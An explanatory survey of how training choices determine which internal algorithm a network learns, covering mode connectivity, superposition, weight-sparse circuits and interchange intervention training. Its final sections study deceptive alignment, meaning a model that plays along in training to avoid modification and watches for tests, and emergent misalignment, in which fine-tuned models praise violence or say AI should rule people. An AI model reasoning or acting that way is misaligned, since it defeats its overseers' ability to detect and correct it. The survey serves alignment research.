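Some networks never settle on one algorithm. Qin and colleagues trained networks on the question-formation task and tested them every 2,000 steps on questions where Move-First and Move-Main give different answers. In some runs, accuracy on these questions swung up and down throughout training, even though accuracy on familiar sentences was stable in every run. They measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints. For example, a run that scores 20%, 80%, 30% and 90% has an average change of 57 points, but someone who looked only at the last score would conclude that the network had learned Move-Main.

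The position of the extra clause in the sentences that networks had to copy helped determine how stable the runs were. None of the 50 seeds learned Move-Main when the clause always came at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cat that can climb", but most did when it always interrupted the main clause, as in "The dog that can bark will sleep". Mixing the two kinds of sentences made more runs unstable.

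The other property was the number of distinct sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied Move-Main only to structures they had seen. With five to 20, many runs kept switching. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on Move-Main. The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copied sentences had the clause at the end, except that networks trained on enough structures settled on Move-First. A data mix that favours the right rule can still give unreliable results if its sentences have too little variety.

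### Why fine-tuning may leave the mechanism alone

Fine-tuning often fails to correct a network that has learned the wrong mechanism. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to photos of ten kinds of object, with the box's position indicating the right answer. One network learned to rely on the box, while another, trained on photos without boxes, relied on the objects. The loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match, but they could find a curved path between them with low loss.

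Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two networks after accounting for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features. The reverse does not hold. In the two-weight example, the point halfway between (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) is (0.5, 2.25), which also fits the data perfectly, though only one of the two solutions uses the first input. They also define a mechanism in terms of which changes to the input leave performance intact, so sorting and counting would be the same mechanism.

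Loss barriers between transformers need careful interpretation because transformers have symmetries beyond reordering neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that accounting for these symmetries when aligning two models can shrink or remove the barrier between them, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) develops the alignment for much larger models. Other barriers reflect a real separation between solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that different optimizers can lead narrow networks to solutions in separate zero-loss regions.

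Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned the box-reliant network on photos without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the loss usually stayed low along the straight line between the network's original and fine-tuned weights, and the network still relied on the box. A large learning rate moved the network across a barrier of higher loss and ended its reliance on the box, but large steps can also destroy useful features from pretraining.

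Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier by raising the loss, up to a cap, at random points between the new weights and the old ones. The other pulls together each class's average activations with and without the box. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 photos without boxes, for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of photos:

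| Method | No box | Box in a random place | Box kept, photo replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

A network that ignores the box should score the same in the first two columns and about 10% in the last. The remedy comes close to that here but worked less well on a 100-class dataset. With boxes in 90% of the original photos, the network still gave the answer that matched the box for 46% of replaced photos. The method also requires someone to know which feature is misleading and to have examples without it.

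### Evidence from larger models

Mechanisms also shift during real pretraining. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models and found that induction heads formed around step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or weakened slightly. Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the prompt, grew steadily stronger from about step 16,000. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt rose gradually throughout, so the shift was not visible in the accuracy curve.

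*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* has the largest comparison that examines a named circuit. It trained three 36-layer models on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary model with 3 billion weights, one that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, and one that looped some of its layers. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. In small networks on the character task, growing and looping also preserved more in-context learning but somewhat weakened recall. These are differences in how much the models rely on a circuit, and the large comparison has only one model of each kind.

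Other large experiments measure only behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's data. After identical post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), that model chose the misaligned answer to 9% of test questions when prompted to behave well, compared with 34% for the model without the documents. But another model, given documents about AI systems behaving badly, did worse than the unmodified model before post-training and better afterwards, so the direction of an early effect can reverse.

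Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, worked with models of up to 284 billion weights. They trained a change into the pretrained model, then added the resulting weight update to the post-trained one. This avoids repeating the post-training, so it doesn't directly test whether the change would survive it.

| Change to training | Largest model tested | Effect measured |
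|---|---|---|
| Identical images in context | About 0.6 million weights in the transformer layers | Whether in-context learning lasts |
| Resetting embeddings from the start | Under 1 million | Use of context for new words |
| Re-weighting data by susceptibility | 3 million | Formation of the induction circuit |
| More varied sentence structures | About 19 million | Which grammatical rule lasts |
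| Removing positional encoding from some layers | 665 million | Lookup by place or by content |
| Random embeddings during fine-tuning | About 770 million | Reasoning about unseen tokens |
| Growing or looping layers | 3 billion | Reliance on induction heads |
| Documents about AI in pretraining | 6.9 billion | Answers to test questions |
| Adding a weight update after post-training | 284 billion | False facts and behaviour |

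Of the large experiments, only the random embeddings and the added weight update were applied to existing language models, while the others trained new ones. Li, Guo and Andreas changed which named algorithm pretrained language models learned, but for a synthetic permutation task. Wang and Murfet changed their data only once, before training, and left adjustments during training to future work. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

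### Checks at later checkpoints and after fine-tuning

Someone who has steered a network toward an algorithm can check whether the result lasts as follows:

1. **Keep training after the scores level off.** The runs should continue well past the point where ordinary accuracy and the test for the algorithm stop changing. At 500,000 steps, in-context learning on the character task had not even peaked.
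2. **Test many checkpoints.** Inputs that separate the candidate algorithms should be part of every evaluation, with the average change between checkpoints reported alongside the final score.
3. **Look inside as well.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes cases where circuits formed before the matching ability improved, so internal changes may give early warning.
4. **Check that the output depends on the circuit.** Finding a circuit is not enough, as the leftover First-Symbol heuristic showed. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training can change how a language model reads a question while the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the model. Removing or patching the circuit at each checkpoint tests whether the model still uses it.
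5. **Fine-tune a control too.** Steered and unsteered networks should go through the same fine-tuning, with several seeds each, before repeating the tests. Some of that fine-tuning should push toward the rival algorithm, since in *Represented but misread* 2,000 examples were enough to shift the model's reading in either direction.

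## Training for mechanisms that people can read or specify

Checking that a model still uses its intended circuit requires finding that circuit first, which is difficult in most networks. Some researchers change training so that whatever the network learns is easier to read. Others specify an algorithm beforehand and train the network to implement it. Only the second approach steers the network toward a particular algorithm, since training for readability doesn't specify which one it should learn.

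### Why one neuron responds to several features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a piece of code is inside quotation marks. Networks would be easier to read if each neuron responded to one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

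Suppose a network has a single number, h, in which to store two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It can dedicate h to x₁ and always lose x₂. It can also store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and the network loses both. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p for the dedicated number and 2p² for the shared one:

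| How often each feature is present | Error with a dedicated number | Error with a shared number |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Sharing is better for rare features, and most features of language are rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposites like the one above. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

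In these cases the readable network has a higher loss than the unreadable one. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control how much features share dimensions in a larger version of the toy network. Ordinary decay left only the most frequent features, while a reversed version, which pulled each feature's weights toward a fixed length, made nearly all the features share dimensions. Among networks of the same width, those with more sharing had a lower loss. They also found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

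Researchers still disagree about how much performance a model loses by being readable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study that linked single-feature neurons to worse performance and another that linked them to greater capacity. Ordinary neurons may also be more useful for interpretation than superposition suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

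### When readability is free

Neurons can mix features even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that the initial weights alone can cause this. A readable solution and an unreadable one may therefore have the same loss, and training choices can determine which one the network learns.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. All the learning rates led to the same loss, but higher ones produced many more neurons that respond to a single feature. At the highest rate, 503 of the features had exactly one such neuron each.

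Those neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong, which filters out weak signals from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1. They added a little weight decay on the biases so that inactive neurons would eventually activate, and removed it for the second half of training. The networks then learned mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate, with no increase in loss.

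The tie depends on the network's width. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases did slightly worse than the others, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. A readable network can therefore require a wider layer, which takes more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by fixing a random subset of connections at zero, but the loss rose considerably.

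Jermyn and colleagues' score for a neuron also misses responses to combinations of features, because they present one feature at a time. They divide the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses. Suppose a neuron receives 1.0 from one feature and 0.3 from each of ten others. With no bias it scores 1/4, and with a bias of −0.3 it scores a perfect 1. Yet it still responds when two of the other features occur together, and about eight features were present at once in these experiments. Even so, they could work out what the neurons compute in the high-scoring networks, but not in the networks with the most mixing.

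### Features that hide from the measure

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to reduce mixing in full language models by changing the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its softmax. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, so it penalizes features spread over several neurons. By itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after it removed this performance loss.

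The researchers then looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they could quickly explain about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 50 billion weights, the figures were 42% and 33%. They looked at 60 neurons from each model, so the gap in the largest model could easily be due to chance.

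LayerNorm may have restored performance by partly undoing SoLU's effect. It rescales small activations, so a feature that SoLU had shrunk could become large again before the next layer. After LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed readable responded weakly to many unrelated inputs. Elhage and colleagues concluded that some features had probably become harder to find. They later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can respond to one feature when strongly active and to many when weakly active.

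Another early method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed it in 2023 to make networks form visible clusters.

### Networks with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited connections as well as activations. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a feature over many neurons, and a reader has fewer connections to trace. They trained transformers on Python code. After every AdamW update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough, so training determined which connections remained, unlike in the toy models, where the connections were random and fixed. The number of weights allowed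 fell steadily during the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The researchers also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

They measured readability by the size of the circuits behind simple behaviours:

1. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
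2. For each task, they trained a mask that turns nodes on or off. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads, writes or compares information. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text.
3. They searched for the smallest set of nodes with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.
4. They counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights between those nodes, and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

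When a sparse model and a dense model (one without the restriction on weights) had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Turning off only the circuit's nodes severely reduced performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily replace them.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

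Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for two. Longer text lowers the average, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The complete model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they also use an average.

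If dense and sparse models learn the same algorithms, sparse training changes how readable an algorithm is without changing which one the model learns. To test whether they do, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Because training pushed the two models to match, these results don't show that a sparse model trained alone would learn the dense model's algorithm.

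### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency.

If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser by allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, since training can choose from more possible connections. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed size and computation as unsolved problems.

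Even in small sparse models, most of the remaining weights resist a short explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when that weight matters. To test the rule on new text, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to repair at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else could repair at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably:

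| Model | Share of weights explained |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest. Part of the gap arises because few individual weights in a dense model have much effect, so there is little for a rule to explain. The rules also describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes.

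### Training to a written algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which turns the test that swaps activations between two runs into a training objective. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph of intermediate results and decides which neurons should hold each one.

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher assigns S to a group of neurons. One run has the inputs (1, 2, 3), so S is 3 and the answer is 6. Another has (4, 5, 6), so S is 9 and the answer is 15. If the researcher copies the chosen neurons' activations from the second run into the first, the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Other outputs suggest that the neurons hold something else:

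| What the chosen neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b, as intended | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| Only a | 9 |
| The complete sum, a + b + c | 15 |

All four networks add correctly in ordinary runs, so this is a mechanism tie. The method breaks it with a second loss, L_INT, that measures the error on swapped runs. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ·L_INT,

where λ sets how much the swaps count. Gradient descent then changes the weights that compute S and those that use it until the output is 12. If L_INT is zero for every possible pair of inputs, the written algorithm correctly describes how the network responds to these swaps.

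Geiger and colleagues tested the method on tasks involving images, navigation instructions and inference between sentences. It did better than adding training examples or training the network to predict the intermediate results, and the networks followed the written algorithms more closely.

The researcher chooses which neurons should carry out each part of the algorithm before training, so nobody can search afterwards for a translation that makes the network fit the algorithm. However, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) warns that different assignments of the same algorithm to a network can give different results. A high score on the swaps used for training is also not independent evidence that the network uses the algorithm, so researchers need new swaps and other tests.

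A network can also give the right answer after every swap while doing extra computation. Suppose it adds S and c correctly, then adds one copy of a and subtracts another. The copies cancel, so L_INT is zero. Replacing only the first copy with its value from the other run would change the answer from 6 to 9. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of transformers with known circuits, uses a strict variant of the training that also penalizes such changes in the answer. Neurons outside the written algorithm then have little influence on the answer, even when researchers alter them one at a time.

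### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing controls where a network learns something without specifying how. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients from chosen examples by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, during backpropagation, so those examples update only a chosen region of the network. The mask does not directly affect the network's output.

Suppose a network outputs w1 + w2 and the right answer is 4. Starting from (0, 0), ordinary gradient descent ends at (2, 2). If a mask blocks the gradient for w2, training ends at (4, 0). Both networks output 4, but setting w1 to zero reduces the output to 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Cloud and colleagues used gradient masks to train abilities into chosen regions of a network, then removed the abilities by deleting those regions. An ability could end up mostly in one region even when the researchers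 had labelled only part of the relevant data.

Each of these training methods requires different knowledge in advance, and so does the subnetwork transplant:

| Method | What researchers need beforehand | What they still don't control |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | A target number of nonzero weights | Which algorithm the network learns |
| Interchange intervention training | The algorithm, its intermediate values and a place for each | Computation outside the written algorithm, except in the strict variant |
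| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the relevant data and a region for it | The algorithm inside that region |
| Subnetwork transplant | A trained network that performs the step, and a way to find it | Whether the new network uses the step as intended |

The algorithm for addition is easy to write down. But for most tasks language models perform, nobody knows an algorithm that works as well as the trained model, so researchers could specify at most a few steps. Data labels are easier to supply, which makes gradient routing more widely usable, but they specify much less of the mechanism.

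### Readable explanations of the wrong computation

Small circuits are useful only if they describe what the complete model does. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' method on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

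Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence that opens with a man's name and "when" after one that opens with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have by choosing which nodes to turn off.

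Circuits found for a sensible task can be wrong too. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …" with "him". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could use either the first person's gender, which is correct, or the opposite of the second person's, which fails when both have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, but many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found only the faulty rule. This is a generalization tie because both rules fit the original sentences, so the loss on those sentences can't show which rule a circuit uses.

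Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded to women's names in a circuit but to men's names in the complete model. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues originally set them to their average activations. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averages are also an incomplete test, because a node that doesn't matter should be replaceable with its value from any other input.

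Counting edges can also mislead because a network can lose most of its edges and still leave a reader with as many nodes to understand. Ten nodes that all connect to ten others have 100 edges. Removing 90% of those edges at random leaves about 10, but there are still 20 nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this effect in image classifiers that were retrained after 70% or 90% of their weights were removed. The remaining weights formed more separate groups. The circuits for recognising each class had about three times fewer weights after 70% removal and nine times fewer after 90%, but slightly more nodes than in the original model.

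Zhang's finding doesn't refute that of Gao and colleagues, because Zhang removed weights after ordinary training, while their models were sparse for much of training. Drori also counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks. Zhang's controls would still improve the comparison. One is a dense model given the same retraining. Another is to compare circuits that match their own models' decisions, including mistakes, equally well. Without this second control, a circuit can look smaller because it reproduces less of its model's behavior.

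Other explanation tools can have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces parts of a model with more readable components. In a small logical model whose circuit was known, the tool matched the model's outputs but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

Researchers can check whether readable explanations are also faithful by testing them on networks whose circuits are already known, such as those in InterpBench. For other networks, an explanation should predict how the complete model behaves on new inputs, as the bracket circuit did and the faulty gender rule did not. Its nodes should mean the same thing in the complete model as they do in the explanation, and the search that found it should fail on absurd tasks and on networks with random weights. Drori proposes finding a search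 that gives faithful circuits, then using it to repeat the comparison between sparse and dense models. If the sparse models' circuits are still smaller at equal performance, sparse training has made the computation itself easier to read. If the gap disappears, the original search produced much of the apparent simplicity.

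## Training for aligned mechanisms in language models

A tester can expose a sorting network that has learned the weaker algorithm by giving it a longer list. It is much harder to tell whether a language model is aligned. One model might behave well in training because it shares its trainers' aims, while another has different aims and behaves well because it expects the trainers to change or discard it otherwise. Researchers call the second model deceptively aligned, or a schemer. Both models get the same score on every training example. They would act differently only where the schemer judged that it could get away with pursuing its own aims, and a capable schemer would watch for tests that imitate such situations.

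### Three models with the same score

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all do perfectly in training:

| Kind of model | Why it behaves well in training | What its weights have to specify | Extra reasoning for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Its own goal is the trainers' goal | The whole of that goal | None |
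| Corrigibly aligned | It tries to find out what the trainers want and do it | A reliable way to identify what they want | A little |
| Deceptively aligned | It wants something else and has to get through training first | Any long-term goal | Working out that it should play along |

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are varied enough to require a full understanding of what the trainers want, which rules out simpler failures. In one such failure, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin during training separates the rule "go right" from the rule "go to the coin", but it doesn't separate the three models in the table, because a deceptively aligned agent would also go to the coin.

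### Does the route through training matter?

Which of the three a training run produces then depends on inductive bias, and Hubinger considers two accounts of how that bias works. Under high path dependence, similar runs can produce very different models depending on what each learned early, whereas under low path dependence they all converge on the same kind of solution regardless of what happened earlier in training.

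His evidence for high path dependence is the 100 copies of BERT that scored alike on ordinary examples but differently on trick ones. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network eventually reaches the exact solution regardless of what it did before, and the work by Mingard and colleagues behind the volume hypothesis. In 2022 he leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

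Experiments on small networks suggest that the effect of training choices on a model's internal algorithm varies between tasks. Reshuffling the data was enough to change how a network tracked permutations, whereas networks trained on varied enough sentences reliably learned the same grammatical rule. Grokking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that all learn to add correctly can still differ internally.

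Path dependence determines how much an early intervention can achieve. If it is high, developers can examine a half-trained model, correct a bad tendency with a little extra data, and expect the correction to last. But a small change in the training recipe might undo the result, so one laboratory's success would be weak evidence that another will succeed. If path dependence is low, later training erases the correction, and only a lasting change to the data or the inductive bias helps, though a recipe that worked once should work again.

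Hubinger also argues for acting before a model becomes deceptive. If developers catch a deceptive model misbehaving and train it not to, gradient descent could make it honest or just more careful about when it misbehaves. He expects the second because it is the smaller change. A model that has not yet become deceptive has no reason to hide anything from whoever examines it.

### The argument from the order of learning

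Under high path dependence, Hubinger's case for deception depends on what a model learns first. Early in training it picks up proxies (rough stand-ins for the intended goal), such as "go right". It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training.

To become internally aligned, a model would need nearly perfect proxies before it understood its training. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy brings less benefit than the last, and gradient descent would improve the model's knowledge instead. The model would then know more about what the trainers want than its proxies express, and gradient descent could lower the loss by making the model use that knowledge. It could do this by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the trainers' wishes, but the pointer would have to be right in every situation that training covers. Hubinger compares a model with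 such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

The other way is for training to turn the model's existing proxies into long-term goals. If a model's goal is to collect coins indefinitely, and it understands its training, then doing whatever the trainers reward serves that goal until the model can pursue coins freely. Hubinger considers this a shorter path, since one change puts to use everything the model knows about what the trainers want. Afterwards the loss no longer depends on what the long-term goal is, so gradient descent does not correct it.

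In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton reaches the opposite conclusion based on the order in which a model learns. Deception requires goal-directed behaviour, goals that extend far into the future, an understanding of the trainers' goal, and awareness of being in training. If a model understands the trainers' goal before it has long-term goals of its own, training can make it adopt that goal, leaving it no conflicting goal to hide. Wheaton expects this order because language models learn about human wishes and ethics during pretraining, before anyone trains them to pursue goals.

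Hubinger points out, however, that pretraining also teaches models how AI training works. Both authors are guessing about the order in which the four properties appear, which researchers could in principle measure. Hubinger thought pretraining alone was unlikely to produce deception, because predicting text is a simple goal to learn. He was more concerned about developers adding a complex goal such as human approval.

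### Simplicity, speed and counting

If path dependence is low, the order of learning doesn't matter, and the result depends on how strongly the inductive bias favours each finished model. Hubinger considers two components of this bias, simplicity and speed. Simplicity is how little information it takes to specify the model's algorithm in its weights, and speed is how little computation the algorithm needs when it runs.

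He assumes that all three models need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in their goals. Suppose the trainers' goal takes 40 bits to specify, the simplest long-term goal takes 15, and each extra bit halves a model's probability. The simplest deceptive model is then 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely as the internally aligned one. Any long-term goal would be enough for a deceptive model, so counting the others would raise the odds further.

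Favouring models that use less computation would favour aligned models, since a schemer has to work out each time that it should act aligned. Hubinger doubts that this helps much. Networks with barely enough weights to fit their training data often do worst on new data, which he takes as a sign that useful training procedures favour simplicity over using less computation. This evidence is indirect, because the number of weights is only a rough measure of computation.

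Hubinger stresses that the size of the gap matters as much as its direction. A gap of 10 bits makes the aligned model about a thousand times less likely than the deceptive one, and a modest change to training might close it. Closing a gap of 10,000 bits would require a different way of training. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true gap, and the bit counts in the example above are invented.

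Joe Carlsmith examined these arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models capable of it. He distinguishes two counting arguments. In the strict one, every goal that fits the training data is about equally likely, so a model will probably be a schemer because most of those goals lead to scheming. In the hazy one, which he finds more persuasive, so many goals would lead to scheming that it deserves substantial probability until someone shows that training selects against it. He expects schemers' goals to have only a small simplicity advantage, because a capable model already represents the trainers' goal and only has to refer to it.

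In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting arguments would also imply that neural networks never generalize. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible cases. If a network is trained on 200 of them, there are 2⁸²⁴ ways to label the rest, and only one is entirely correct. Someone who counted these labelings would expect the network to fail, yet networks often succeed on such tasks. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible goals provides no evidence about which goals training produces.

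Hubinger has replied that the overfitting example counts the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to far more weight settings, or far more short programs, than complicated ones do, so someone who counts those instead of functions will expect networks to generalize, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This keeps counting usable as a method, but defenders of the argument now have to show that schemers take up more of the weight space, and nobody has measured that. Patterning, the method of choosing data by its effect on particular solutions, can't provide the measurement because it needs a trained example of each solution.

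Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting because researchers spent decades finding methods that prevent it, whereas nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This reply seems weaker, because ordinary networks that can memorize random labels still generalize when trained on true ones, without special precautions.

A counting argument, as *counting arguments in ai safety* sets it out, applies only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The disagreement is therefore about whether training provides such a reason. If training strongly favours what developers intend, the number of alternatives hardly matters. Fine-tuning experiments can test how strongly it does so, although most of them involve models that misbehave openly.

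### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as praising violence or saying that AI should rule over people. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a security class.

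*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found internal features that resemble bad characters and become more active in the misaligned models. Misalignment rose when they increased the activity of one such feature and fell when they reduced it, which is evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

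A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to be harmful in general, and both fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the general solution. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty that grew as the model's answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's, so that only its medical advice could change freely. The penalty was based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

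The general solution was more efficient than the other, meaning it reached a lower loss for a change of the same size. It was also more stable, meaning random disturbances raised its loss less.

The two-weight example illustrates efficiency. Let w1 be a tendency to give bad medical advice and w2 a tendency to be harmful about everything, and suppose the medical data require w1 + 2·w2 = 5. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), which relies mainly on the general tendency because each unit of w2 contributes twice as much to fitting the data as a unit of w1. A penalty on harmful answers elsewhere pushes w2 to zero, leaving (5, 0) as the only solution. Its sum of squares is 25, compared with 5 for (1, 2), so removing the penalty and adding weight decay would move the weights back to (1, 2).

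The experiment by Soligo, Turner and colleagues comes close to steering a language model between two named solutions. The penalty acts directly on the behaviour that distinguishes them, so a change in that behaviour alone would be weak evidence of a new mechanism. But the researchers also found a separate direction in the activations for each solution, and adding either direction to the original model produced the matching kind of misalignment.

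Changing the learning rate schedule has much less effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They looked for a run that fitted the bad advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between schedules shrank as they tested on more questions, and no schedule clearly avoided the general solution. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so a fair comparison requires models that have learned the bad advice equally well.

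Some emergent misalignment may come from forgetting earlier safety training rather than from learning to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. The models' activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the later variation in scores between questions, which suggests the starting model partly determines where misalignment appears.

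### Shared components and fragile effects

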